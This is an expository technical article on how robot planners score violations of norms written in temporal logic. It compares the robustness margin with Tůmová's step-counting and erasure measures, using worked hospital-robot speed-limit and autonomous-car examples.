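# Measuring how badly a plan violates a norm in temporal-logic planning

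## Norms as temporal-logic formulas and the limits of a yes-or-no verdict

In robot planning, a norm is a rule that people expect a robot to obey, such as a speed limit in a corridor or a duty to answer a call. Planning software can account for a norm only once somebody has written it in a formal language. Since most norms concern what happens over time, many researchers use temporal logic, a family of languages with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A trajectory, the sequence of states a robot passes through while carrying out a plan, either satisfies a temporal-logic formula or violates it.

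A yes-or-no verdict is enough as long as some plan satisfies every norm. Often none does, and the planner has to choose among plans that all violate at least one norm. To choose, it needs a violation measure, a function that gives each trajectory a number for how badly it breaks the norm. Researchers have proposed many such measures since 2009, and which plan counts as the least bad depends on the measure.

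### Writing a norm as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from propositions, statements that are true or false at each time step, such as "the robot is within the speed limit". The connectives "not" (¬), "and" and "if … then" (→) combine them, and four operators place them in time. G p means that p holds at every step from now on. F p means that p holds at some step, now or later, and X p that it holds at the next step. For p U q to hold, q has to hold at some step and p at every step before it. A hospital robot's norms come out short:

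- G slow: always keep to the speed limit.
- F delivered: eventually deliver the medicine.
- G (request → X answer): answer every request at the next step.
- ¬enter U cleared: stay out of the ward until a nurse clears it.

The order of negation and G changes what a formula requires. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give a mobile robot a formula that ends in ¬G epoxy, which they describe as an order to avoid the epoxy floor. Read strictly, ¬G epoxy requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at some step. The formula for avoiding the floor altogether is G ¬epoxy.

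G and F correspond to two kinds of obligation that legal theorists already distinguish: maintenance obligations, whose content must hold at every instant while they are in force, and achievement obligations, whose content must hold at least once. Governatori (2014) sets out this correspondence in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, but doubts that LTL suits real-life norms. His example is a fictional privacy act that forbids collecting personal information without a court order, excuses an illegal collection if the collector destroys the data before looking at it, and forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. He translated "permitted" as "will eventually happen" and found a course of events that satisfied every formula but broke the rule on medical information.

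Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the problem was the translation. They wrote three ordinary LTL formulas that sort every course of events into compliant, weakly compliant (each illegal collection is remedied later) and violating. The reply looks right for this example, but it does not address another of Governatori's remarks, which matters more for planning. He
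 remarked that a norm differs from other constraints because breaking it does not halt the system. The robot continues in an illegal state, and what it does there can be better or worse.

LTL contains no measured quantities. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with comparisons between a quantity and a threshold, and adds time limits to the operators. With v for the robot's speed in metres per second, a limit of 1.0 becomes 1.0 − v ≥ 0, and the norm over steps 0 to 9 becomes G[0,9] (1.0 − v ≥ 0). F[0,300] sets a deadline of 300 seconds. Norms often need both features. One norm in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) requires agents in the cleaner role to clean a river within 20 steps of finding it more than 30% polluted. The value of 1.0 − v also gives more information than a truth value. At a speed of 1.8 it is −0.8, and the STL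 score called the robustness margin is built on this number.

Someone still has to choose which formula best represents a given rule. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm push a cube across a grid of nine cells with the centre cell off limits (their rules are in a different logic, but the difficulty is the same). "Off limits" can apply to the cube's centre or to its whole footprint, and a planner can check it at separate time steps or continuously along the path. All of these are faithful readings of the same law, but they led to drastically different rates of compliance. A violation measure depends on which reading is chosen. For example, if the planner checks a speed limit once a second, the measure misses a burst of speeding between two checks.

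### How a planner uses a formula

Planners usually translate a formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads a trajectory step by step and tracks what the formula still requires. For "answer every request at the next step", the automaton needs three states: "nothing owed", "answer owed", and "broken". It starts in "nothing owed", and a request moves it to "answer owed". If the next step brings an answer, it returns to "nothing owed", unless that step also brings a new request, in which case it stays in "answer owed". If the next step brings no answer, it moves to "broken" and stays there. Suppose a patient calls at step 0, the robot answers at step 1 just as a second patient calls, and the robot does nothing at step 2. The automaton is in "answer owed" after steps 0 and 1, and in "broken" from step 2 on.

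LTL is defined over infinite trajectories, so there is no last step at which to give a verdict. Instead, the usual machine, a Büchi automaton, accepts a trajectory if its run visits accepting states infinitely often. In the example, the first two states are accepting. The automaton for "eventually deliver" has two states, "waiting" and "done", and only "done" is accepting, so a robot that never delivers fails.

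The planner also needs a model of the world, which is a graph of the situations the robot can be in, with the propositions that hold in each and the moves between them. The planner combines this graph with the automaton into a product, whose states are pairs such as "robot in the corridor, answer owed". Each time the robot moves, the automaton reads the propositions and updates its state, so a path through the product records both the robot's movements and its status under the norm. The planner searches the product for a lasso, a finite path that leads into a loop containing an accepting state. The plan is the sequence of robot situations along that lasso.

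If a compliant plan exists, the product contains a lasso, so if the search finds none, no plan in that model satisfies the formula. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, though Tumova and colleagues note that it is usually much smaller in practice. The search takes time proportional to the size of the product.

Because robots slip and people move unpredictably, many planners use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. A plan then becomes a policy, a rule that picks an action given what has happened so far. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes the standard construction. The planner again forms a product, here of the MDP and a deterministic automaton. The paper uses a Rabin automaton, which has a more elaborate acceptance rule than a Büchi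 automaton. The planner then finds the regions of the product where the robot can stay forever while satisfying the formula, and uses linear programming to compute the highest probability of reaching one. The best policy is one that attains that probability.

### When every plan fails

These methods determine whether and how the robot can comply, but they offer little when it cannot. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) write that planners of the time ordinarily found a strategy that satisfied the specification if one existed and otherwise reported failure. Their example is a car in city traffic that should stay in its lane and not hit anything, but has to leave the lane for a while to get round a parked car. A human driver does this without much thought, but a planner that treats both rules as absolute reports failure.

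In an MDP the failure takes a different form: every policy can get the same score. Kasenberg and Scheutz simulate a vacuuming robot with the norm G roomsClean, "all rooms are always clean". A person in the building makes a new mess with probability 0.2 at each step, each mess takes two steps to vacuum, and the robot has to stop to recharge. Sooner or later a room will be dirty, so the probability of satisfying the norm is zero whether the robot cleans whenever its battery allows or sits in the charger forever. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that a method that maximizes this probability then can't distinguish between policies. This happens even with a single norm, when there is no other norm for it to conflict with.

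In *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, Tabuada and Neider (2015) define the meaning of LTL as a valuation, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The value of G p is the smallest value that p takes at any step, so a single 0 makes the whole formula 0, and further zeros change nothing. Likewise, once the automaton enters the state "broken", it keeps no record of how the trajectory got there or of what follows, so a robot that breaks the speed limit at step 1 gains nothing by slowing down at step 2.

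Tabuada and Neider's remedy was to give the formula more truth values. They observe that G p can be satisfied in only one way but violated in several, some worse than others. Their robust LTL has five grades for G p: p always holds; it fails at only finitely many steps; it holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often; it holds at at least one step but only finitely many; it never holds. The scheme is attractive because nobody has to supply costs or weights, but its grades are too coarse for a robot on a short errand. A robot that breaks the limit and then keeps to it for ever gets the same grade whether it lapsed once or ten times, and regardless of how large each lapse was.

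The overview by Tumova and colleagues lists other options that change the problem, by revising the specification until the robot can meet it, adding assumptions about the surroundings, or giving the robot new skills. The remaining option keeps the norm as it stands and looks for the behaviour that comes closest to it, which they call the optimal satisfaction problem. From 2013 planners did this by letting the automaton ignore a step (a suspension) for a penalty, and other methods score the trajectory directly, but both approaches require someone to define "closest".

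### Violation measures and soundness

A violation measure c assigns each trajectory y a nonnegative number c(y), and a higher number means a worse violation. Trajectory y is at least as good as y′ when c(y) ≤ c(y′), and the least bad plans are those with the lowest value. Any two trajectories can be compared, but they can also tie, and sometimes the designer wants ties. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, sort costs into bands partly because the difference between driving 0.5 and 1.0 km/h over the limit might not matter in practice, while 10 km/h over is much worse.

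When the outcome of each plan is certain, only the order of the severity scores matters, so squaring them all would leave the ranking unchanged. Under uncertainty, the planner typically averages over outcomes, so the spacing between scores matters too. For example, a certain violation with a score of 1 has an average of 1, while a one-in-four chance of a violation with a score of 3 has an average of 0.75, so the planner prefers the risky plan. If the scores are squared, the averages become 1 and 2.25, and the planner prefers the certain violation.

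A measure must at least be sound, meaning that it never scores a violating trajectory as compliant. Halder and colleagues start from a score η that should be negative for a violation, and define the cost as c(y) = −min(0, η(y)), which is positive only when the score is negative. Their score is sound if η ≥ 0 guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the norm, in which case every violation has a positive cost. It is reverse sound if η < 0 guarantees a violation, in which case no compliant trajectory is penalized. The terms vary across papers. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) uses "complete" only for a measure with both properties, whereas *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) uses "soundness" for both directions.

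A measure can easily lose soundness by accident. Suppose a norm limits a robot's speed to 1.0 m/s at every step, and a measure compares the robot's average speed with that limit. A robot that drives at 1.8 m/s for one step and 0.5 m/s for the other nine averages 0.63 m/s, so the measure counts it as compliant even though it broke the norm. A measure that penalises speeds of 0.9 m/s or more is sound because it penalises every violation, but it also penalises a robot that lawfully drives at 0.95 m/s.

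Soundness alone is of limited use to a planner. A measure that gives 0 to every compliant trajectory and 1 to every violating one is sound and reverse sound, but it is equivalent to a yes-or-no verdict. Useful measures differ only in how they order the violating trajectories.

### Four routes through a hospital

Suppose a hospital robot must stay at or below 1.0 m/s at each of ten one-second steps, numbered 0 to 9. It can take one of four routes, which differ only in the robot's speed, and all four break the limit. The table shows the excess over the limit in m/s, with a dash for each step where the robot complies.

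| Plan | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| B | – | – | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | – |
| C | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | – | – | – | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – | – | – | – |

All four plans violate G[0,9] (1.0 − v ≥ 0), so a planner that uses only the formula's verdict cannot identify the least bad one. Plan A reaches 1.8 m/s, nearly twice the limit, and is back within it a second later. Plan B never exceeds 1.1 m/s but spends most of the run at that speed. Plan C complies until the last two steps, and plan D has a moderate violation early on.

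## Measuring a violation at its worst moment, from 2009

For a single step, 1.0 − v shows how far the hospital robot is from its speed limit. The robustness margin extends this measure to a whole trajectory and to any formula built from such comparisons. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) developed it in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* for testing physical systems, where knowing only that a signal passes can mislead. In one of their examples, a signal that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. They show two signals that meet this requirement, but the one with the smaller margin fails when they add a little noise to it.

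### From a distance to a recursive score

Fainekos and Pappas measure how far a trajectory lies from the boundary of the set of trajectories that satisfy a formula. The distance is positive inside the set and negative outside it. The distance between two trajectories is the largest gap between them at any moment. If one robot drives 0.1 m/s faster than another, their speed trajectories are 0.1 m/s apart whether the difference lasts one second or six.

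The set of satisfying trajectories is usually too complicated to compute, so Fainekos and Pappas replaced the exact distance with an estimate that follows the structure of the formula. They worked in metric temporal logic, whose propositions stand for regions of the state space. In 2010 Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, carried the estimate over to STL. It gives every formula a margin ρ at every step t:

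| Formula | Margin at step t |
|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | the value of f at t |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ) between t+a and t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ) between t+a and t+b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each step t′ between t+a and t+b, take the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t′ and the lowest ρ(φ) from t up to t′; the margin is the largest of these |

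The score of a whole trajectory is the margin of the norm at step 0. Margins combine by the same rules as truth values. If true is +1 and false is −1, as in Donzé and Maler, then "and" takes the smaller value, "or" takes the larger, and the same table gives the ordinary true-or-false verdict. The margin version changes only the first row, where a measured difference replaces the +1 or −1.

Under the norm G[0,9] (1.0 − v ≥ 0), each hospital route's score is therefore the lowest value that 1.0 − v takes over the ten steps. Plan A scores −0.8, plan B −0.1, plan C −0.5 and plan D −0.25. The least bad plan is B, followed by D, C and A. Plan B ranks first even though it breaks the limit at six of the ten steps, more than any other plan, because it never exceeds the limit by more than 0.1.

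### What a negative margin means

The central theorem in Fainekos and Pappas is that a disturbance smaller than the margin cannot change the verdict. In STL, suppose a trajectory has a margin of size r, and a disturbance changes every compared quantity by less than r at every step. Each entry in the first row of the table then changes by less than r. Taking a minimum or maximum or flipping a sign cannot enlarge that change, so the final score also changes by less than r and cannot cross zero.

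For a trajectory that violates the norm, the theorem gives a lower bound on the change needed to make it comply. Plan A's margin is −0.8, so changing the speed at any or all of its steps by less than 0.8 m/s would not make it comply. Donzé and Maler add that the margin also covers changes to the thresholds in the formula. For Plan A to comply without changing its speeds, the limit would have to rise to at least 1.8 m/s.

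The same reading works for more complicated norms. In *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) apply it to a requirement that a signal settle within 10 time units after a switch turns on, meaning that it starts an 8-unit stretch in which it stays within 0.5 of some constant level. In their example, the 8-unit stretch with the least variation ranges from 1.75 to 3.0. The best level is the midpoint, 2.375, and the signal strays from it by up to 0.625, so the margin is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. Lowering the peak by 0.125 and raising the low points by the same amount would make the signal meet the requirement.

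For a plain speed limit the bound is exact, because the robot can correct each step separately. With other formulas the recursive estimate can fall short of the true distance. Fainekos and Pappas give an example for a compliant signal, and reversing its sign gives one for a violation. Suppose a robot must keep out of two overlapping zones in a corridor, one between −1 and 2 metres and the other between −2 and 1. A robot at 0 needs to move 1 metre to leave either zone, so its margin is −1. But either move leaves it inside the other zone, so it has to move 2 metres to leave both. A robot at 0.9 has to move only 1.1 metres to leave both, but its margin is worse, at −1.1. The margin therefore ranks the two robots in the opposite order from the true distance.

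A margin of exactly zero can also mean either that the formula is satisfied or that it is violated. The formula ¬(1.0 − v ≥ 0) requires the robot to drive faster than 1.0 m/s. At exactly 1.0 m/s, the robot violates it with a margin of 0. Apart from such boundary cases, the margin is sound and reverse sound.

The minimum suits Fainekos and Pappas's purpose. If disturbances move the real trajectory at most δ from the planned one, and the planned one has a margin above δ, then the real one complies too. A single weak moment can break that guarantee, so the margin should be measured at the weakest moment. The theorem also applies to violations, but someone choosing between two violations rarely needs to know how much noise would make each one comply.

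### What the minimum ignores

Because the score is a minimum, once a plan has violated a norm by some amount, further violations of the same size or smaller don't change the score. Plan B could drive at 1.1 m/s for all ten steps and still score −0.1, and Plan A could drive at 1.8 m/s for all ten and still score −0.8.

Once the worst moment has passed, returning to compliance also does nothing to improve the score. After plan A reaches 1.8 m/s at step 1, every continuation that stays at or below 1.8 m/s gets the same score. The margin still improves on a yes-or-no verdict, because a plan scores better when its worst moment is milder. A planner that recalculates at every step and scores only the steps ahead would again have a reason to slow down, but it would be minimising the worst violation still to come rather than the worst violation of the whole trip.

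When plans tie, the planner's other objectives decide between them, and these can favour a plan that keeps violating the norm. Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025), in *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, minimise a penalty on the robot's states and control inputs minus a weighted margin. They also require the margin not to be negative, so a planner looking for the least bad violation would have to drop that requirement. If it does, and the penalty falls only on the control input, which is acceleration, then braking adds to the penalty while staying at 1.8 m/s does not, so after its worst moment the robot does best to keep speeding.

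In two other examples, the margin also doesn't reflect how long a violation lasts. In the overview by Tumova and colleagues, a robot has to stay within range of a wifi router, and the margin of a route that leaves the range depends only on the route's furthest point from the router. Halder and colleagues compare two ways for a car to pass a broken-down vehicle. The car leaves its lane by the same maximum distance in both, but returns to it in only one. Because the margin for staying in lane is the same for both, Halder and colleagues consider it unsuitable on its own for choosing between violations.

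"Eventually" has the opposite problem, because its margin records only the best moment. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that must rise above zero at some point within a time window. One is positive for much of the window, one has a brief spike, and one rises above zero just before the window ends. All three reach the same peak, so they get the same margin, even though a slight delay would make the third signal fail. To address this, they added a second score, time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. Other researchers later replaced the minimum with averages.

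The minimum is arguably a suitable measure for norms where the harm depends only on the peak. If an overload permanently cracks a floor, for example, a second overload of the same size may add no harm. A speed limit in a corridor full of patients is different, because every second of speeding puts someone at risk. The formula doesn't distinguish these cases, since both norms have the form "always stay below the limit".

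### When a norm mixes units

Units don't affect the ranking when a norm concerns a single quantity. Measuring the hospital robot's speed in centimetres per second multiplies every margin by 100, so plan B still ranks first. Units can change the ranking when a norm combines several quantities, because taking the minimum then means comparing numbers in different units.

Suppose a robot must always move at 1.0 m/s or less and stay at least 0.5 metres from people. We write this as G ((1.0 − v ≥ 0) and (d − 0.5 ≥ 0)), where v is the robot's speed and d is the distance to the nearest person. On the hurried route, the robot reaches 1.4 m/s, which is 0.4 m/s too fast, and comes within 0.4 metres of someone, which is 0.1 metres too close. On the crowded route, it reaches 1.1 m/s, which is 0.1 m/s too fast, and comes within 0.2 metres, which is 0.3 metres too close. The table shows each route's score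 under four choices of scale and gives, in brackets, the rule that sets the score.

| Speed | Distance | Hurried route | Crowded route | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m/s | metres | −0.4 (speed) | −0.3 (distance) | crowded |
| m/s | centimetres | −10 (distance) | −30 (distance) | hurried |
| share of 2 m/s | share of 10 m | −0.2 (speed) | −0.05 (speed) | crowded |
| share of 2 m/s | share of 1 m | −0.2 (speed) | −0.3 (distance) | hurried |

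The second row differs from the first only in stating the distance rule in centimetres. The norm and the robot are the same, but the distance rule now determines both scores, and the hurried route wins. Converting the speed rule to centimetres per second as well would restore the original order, but no such fix exists for quantities that share no unit, such as a distance and a temperature.

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this difficulty the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. They study falsification, the search for an input that makes a system violate its requirements, and note that a speed in km/h and an engine speed in revolutions per minute can mask each other's contribution to the margin. Their remedy is a search that includes a bandit algorithm, which divides effort among options according to how well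 each has performed. This makes violations easier to find, but a planner comparing two violations still needs to know which is worse.

Chalupa and colleagues say their score inherits this problem from the standard STL margin. When a formula mixes physical units, they write, the result has no direct physical interpretation. They suggest making every quantity dimensionless first, for example by dividing signals and thresholds by known operating bounds. The last two rows of the table do this, and both express speed as a share of the robot's top speed of 2 m/s. The third row expresses distance as a share of the scanner's 10-metre range, and the fourth as a share of the 1 metre of clearance in a narrow corridor. Both distance bounds are reasonable, but they produce opposite rankings.

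Normalising removes the dependence on units, but the designer still has to choose a bound for each quantity and accept that equal shares of those bounds are equally bad. Coming 1 metre too close is as bad as exceeding the speed limit by 0.2 m/s with the 10-metre bound, and by 2 m/s with the 1-metre bound. Someone who knows the hospital could defend one of these rates, but the norm doesn't specify either.

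Normalising can also make sound comparisons unreliable. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) describes a way to scale the margin to values between 0 and 1, starting from a fixed range for each signal. The range used to scale a whole formula can also depend on the particular signal and moment, so one signal can have a lower scaled score than another without being closer to a violation in absolute terms.

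The geometric version of the margin requires the same choice, though less obviously. Fainekos and Pappas need a distance between states before they can measure the margin. If a state consists of a speed and a position, whoever defines that distance has to decide how many metres per second count as much as one metre.

### Still the standard objective

Despite this, the margin is still widely used. Halder and colleagues report that many planners optimise it, that only a few optimise time robustness, and that studies of unavoidable STL violations typically use the margin to measure how bad the violation is. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, define the planning problem as finding the signal values that maximise the margin while respecting the system's dynamics. Their comparisons count robots with a given capability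 in a region, so a margin of −1 means the region is one robot short at the worst moment.

Much recent work tries to compute the margin rather than question it. Minimum and maximum are hard for optimisation software to handle because they have kinks, where a small change in the trajectory switches which step sets the score. The exact approach encodes each choice with a yes-or-no variable, and the computation can grow exponentially. Smith and Leahy replaced that encoding with one based on logical constraints. Their method was 50% to 96% faster than the open-source solver SCIP on their problems, although the commercial solver Gurobi outperformed it.

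Others replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. A common one for the values a₁, …, aₘ is −(1/k) log(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ)), which gets closer to the true minimum as k grows. Han and colleagues prove that this approximation is always too low when there are two or more values, and their bound on the error grows with the number of steps that share the lowest value. The approximation therefore penalizes duration, which the exact margin ignores.

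The effect can be large enough to change which plan ranks best. Suppose the hospital robot drives at 0.5 m/s whenever it complies. With k = 10, plan B scores about −0.28 and plan D about −0.32, so B is still the least bad. With k = 5, B falls to −0.46 and D only to −0.41, so D ranks best. An engineer who lowers k to keep the calculation stable would unintentionally change which violation counts as worse. Han and colleagues avoid this by giving each minimum an extra variable that may not exceed any of the values, and then maximising that variable. The best achievable score is then the true margin, with no k to tune, but it again ignores how long a violation lasts.

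The margin also needs a quantity to measure. "All rooms are clean" is either true or false at each step, so its margin can only be +1 or −1, and a single dirty moment brings the minimum to −1. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuuming robot can't keep every room clean for ever, so it would score −1 whether it cleaned all day or never left its charger. A designer could replace the proposition with a quantity, such as the area of dirty floor, but a norm like "answer every request at the next step" has no obvious quantity.

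## Counting violating time steps, from 2013

A planner can measure how badly a robot violates a norm by counting the time steps at which the robot breaks it, even though each proposition is only true or false. In 2013, Jana Tůmová and several colleagues, most of them at MIT, built planners that use this count. They also published a simpler scheme that year, which rewards the robot for each norm it obeys completely.

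### All or nothing

In the simpler scheme, Tůmová and colleagues attach a reward to each LTL formula in a mission. A trajectory earns the reward only if it satisfies the whole formula, and the planner maximizes the total. They tested the scheme on a simulated military rescue with three captured units, seven enemy targets and three vehicles. Bringing a captured unit back to base earns 10 points, and getting a vehicle home intact earns 1. No plan can save all three units, and the rescue means losing at least one vehicle. The best plan sacrifices a drone and brings two units home.

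All-or-nothing rewards suit that mission fairly well. A drone is lost whether it is destroyed at the start or near the end, and a captured unit left halfway to base is still not rescued. All-or-nothing rewards don't suit a speed limit, because all four hospital routes get no reward, the same as a route that speeds at every step.

The group therefore developed a second measure for safety rules such as "do not drive on the sidewalk". *Algorithms for minimum-violation planning with formal specifications* (Reyes Castro, Tůmová and colleagues, 2014) presents it alongside the reward scheme.

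### Erasing steps until the rest complies

The new measure first appeared in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013), whose planner breaks only the least important rules, and for the shortest possible time. The details are in Tůmová's doctoral thesis, *Quantitative Formal Methods for High-level Robot Path Planning* (2013). She calls the measure the level of unsafety. For a norm with weight w and a trajectory y, it is

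λ(y) = w × the smallest number of steps one must erase from y so that the remaining steps satisfy the norm.

Erasing steps affects only the score, and the robot still drives every step. Tůmová illustrates this with a robot that visits a series of regions. In a hospital version, the robot visits the lobby, the lab, the ward, the front desk, the ward again and the exit, in that order. The rule "never enter the ward" has weight 1. Erasing both ward visits makes the rest comply, so the score is 2. The rule "visit the lab only after the front desk" has weight 3. Erasing the single lab visit is enough, so the score is 3. A robot that goes from the lobby to the lab and straight to the exit scores 0 on the first rule and 3 on the second, so the penalty for skipping the front desk is the same as for going there too late.

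The score is zero exactly when the trajectory complies, so the measure is sound and reverse sound. Erasure depends only on which trajectories satisfy the formula, so logically equivalent formulas always give the same count. This is an advantage over the robustness margin, which can depend on how someone breaks a norm into smaller parts.

### How the planner finds the cheapest erasure

Even a ten-step trajectory has 1,024 possible sets of steps to erase. Tůmová avoids trying them by building the price into the automaton:

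1. Translate the norm into a finite automaton. The speed limit needs one state, with a transition back to itself for any step within the limit and no transition for a step above it.
2. Add to every state a loop that accepts any step at all, at a price of w. The original transitions stay free. Taking a paid loop is a suspension: the automaton ignores the step and stays in the state it was in.
3. Form the usual product with the map of the robot's moves. Each edge of it now has a violation price and a distance.
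4. Run Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a graph. It compares violation first and uses distance to break ties.

For the speed limit, each step above 1.0 m/s forces the automaton to take a loop of weight w, so the total weight is w times the number of speeding steps. Tůmová proves that for any such norm, the lowest total weight of any run of the automaton equals the level of unsafety. Kasenberg and Scheutz later used suspensions in MDPs too.

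She tested the planner on a simulated car in a grid of 240 cells, with sidewalks and three north–south roads of two lanes each. The car had to reach a goal without driving on the sidewalk or heading the wrong way in a lane. Avoiding the sidewalk had the highest priority, followed by driving in the correct direction and then taking a short route. The table gives the result for each of her six obstacle arrangements.

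| Obstacles | Sidewalk score | Direction score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| In the right lane of two roads | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| On all three roads | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| Two roads closed, two obstacles close together on the third | 0 | 7 | 32 |
| No way through without the sidewalk | 3 | 1 | 32 |
| The same, with obstacles in other places | 3 | 1 | 20 |

In the third arrangement, the car scores 4 for driving round a single obstacle. It spends two steps going north in the southbound lane and one step facing sideways during each of its two lane changes. In the second arrangement, it drives 30 cells to avoid any violation. The product had 24,000 states. Building it took about eight minutes on a laptop and the search took between one and twenty minutes, which is far too slow for a car in traffic.

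### What the count ignores

With a weight of 1, the four hospital routes score 1 (plan A), 6 (B), 2 (C) and 2 (D). Apart from the tie, this reverses the order that the margin gave. Plan A is now the least bad although it is the fastest of the four, and it would still have scored 1 if it had reached 3 m/s during its one second of speeding. C and D tie although C exceeds the limit by twice as much.

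The count favours returning to compliance, because each further violating step adds to the score. But it can also favour short, severe violations. Over its six seconds of speeding, plan B covers 0.6 metres more than the limit allows. A robot that needs those 0.6 metres to arrive on time could instead drive at 1.6 m/s for one second. That would lower its score from 6 to 1, so a planner that minimises the count would choose it. Whether this is an improvement depends on the corridor; among patients on crutches, one second at 1.6 m/s is probably worse than six seconds at 1.1 m/s.

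A proposition's truth value may not reflect the size of a violation, even when the norm concerns something countable. "All rooms are clean" is false whether one room is dirty or ten are, so either case adds one unit per step to the violation score. If a designer writes a separate norm for each room, ten dirty rooms add ten units per step, because Tůmová adds up the scores of rules with the same priority. The ten norms together require exactly what the single norm requires, yet they rank some plans differently. Under the ten norms, a plan that leaves one room dirty for five steps scores better than a plan that leaves ten rooms dirty for one step, but under the single norm it scores worse.

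### The length of a step

A count of steps also depends on where one step ends and the next begins. Suppose the hospital robot's planner uses two-second steps, starting at second 0, and treats a step as violating if the robot speeds at any time during it. The counts change as follows.

| Plan | One-second steps | Two-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 |

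Plan C now ties with A, and D ranks below C, even though C and D both speed for two seconds. C's two seconds fall within one long step, while D's are spread over two steps.

Unequal steps cause a bigger distortion. In many planners, a step is a move from one region of the map to the next, however long that takes. If the corridor where plan B speeds is a single region, B's six seconds of speeding count as one step and B ties with A. Splitting the corridor into six regions would raise B's score to 6 without changing what the robot does.

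Tůmová's remedy is to multiply the penalty for each erased step by the length of the move that leads into it, measured as distance or travel time. With travel time, plan B scores 6 however the map divides the corridor, as long as no region mixes lawful driving with speeding. Weighting doesn't fix the problem in the table, though. The scores in the right-hand column become 2, 6, 2 and 4 seconds, and D still scores worse than C because each violating step counts in full even if the robot speeds for only half of it.

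She points out that duration is not always the right measure either. Breaking the rule "do not stay in the left lane" should count as worse the longer the car stays, but the severity of breaking "never enter the left lane" should not depend on how long the moves take. Her combined measure lets the designer choose for each rule whether to weight the erased steps.

### Timing violations on a real vehicle

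*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) applied duration weighting to a car that moves continuously instead of from cell to cell. The planner picks random positions and headings for the car, connects each one to its neighbours by curves that the car can drive, and records how long each curve takes. The penalty for a curve that violates a rule is the curve's duration times the rule's weight. For each position and automaton state, the planner keeps the least-violating route found so far and replaces it when a new sample leads to a better one.

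They prove that, with probability one, the plan converges to the best possible plan as the number of samples grows. More samples also shorten the curves, which reduces the error from counting a partly violating curve in full.

The planner improves its plan as it runs, so the violation can fall with more computing time. In one simulation, the plan found after 60 seconds had a total violation of 28.3 for the direction and lane-changing rules. After 120 seconds the total was 1.6, because the planner had found a much longer route that broke the direction rule only briefly, while turning into the lane.

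The group also ran the planner on a self-driving golf cart on the campus of the National University of Singapore. The cart detected obstacles with laser range finders and planned while travelling at about 10 km/h. It moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car, then returned to its own lane, even though the road curved and the shortest path would have cut through the oncoming lane.

Their construction, as printed, differs from erasure in one detail. In Tůmová's thesis, a suspension leaves the automaton in its current state, but here a penalized step can move it to any state. If a robot spends three steps in the lab before it has been to the front desk, erasure counts all three as violations. Here, the automaton can count one step as a violation, move to the state "desk visited", and accept the other two without penalty. The rules in the group's experiments each have a one-state automaton,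 so this did not affect their results. With a longer rule, it could change which plan has the lowest penalty.

### How prices change the route

The weight w affects the ranking only when the planner can trade the norm against something else, so it has no effect if the planner considers only one norm and compares violation before everything else.

Reyes Castro and colleagues show this with a car that has to pass two obstacles in its lane. At first the planner penalizes only driving on the sidewalk or in the wrong direction. The car passes the first obstacle, returns to its lane, and moves out again for the second, for a total violation of 46.4. The group then adds a penalty of 10 for each crossing of the dotted centre line, regardless of how long the crossing takes. That raises this route's total to 87.4, so the planner now chooses to stay in the wrong lane between the obstacles, for a total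 of 84.1.

The margin between the two routes is small. The first route's total rises by 41, which is roughly consistent with four crossings. If the second route crosses the line twice, the preferred route changes at a penalty between 8 and 9 per crossing, so the car would weave between the lanes at 8 but stays on the wrong side of the road at 10.

If the hospital penalized each crossing of the speed limit, however long the robot stayed above it, all four routes would tie again, because each breaks the limit in one unbroken stretch.

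In the thesis, Tůmová discourages weaving with a different rule, which requires a car that returns from the wrong lane to stay in its own lane for at least four steps. Each erased step adds a penalty of 3. If the car returns too briefly between two long stretches in the wrong lane, the smallest penalty comes from erasing the steps in the correct lane, which joins the two stretches into one. A return of one, two or three steps therefore adds a penalty of 3, 6 or 9, and a return of four steps adds none. She chose the penalty per step so that even the worst case adds less than ten steps in the wrong direction would.

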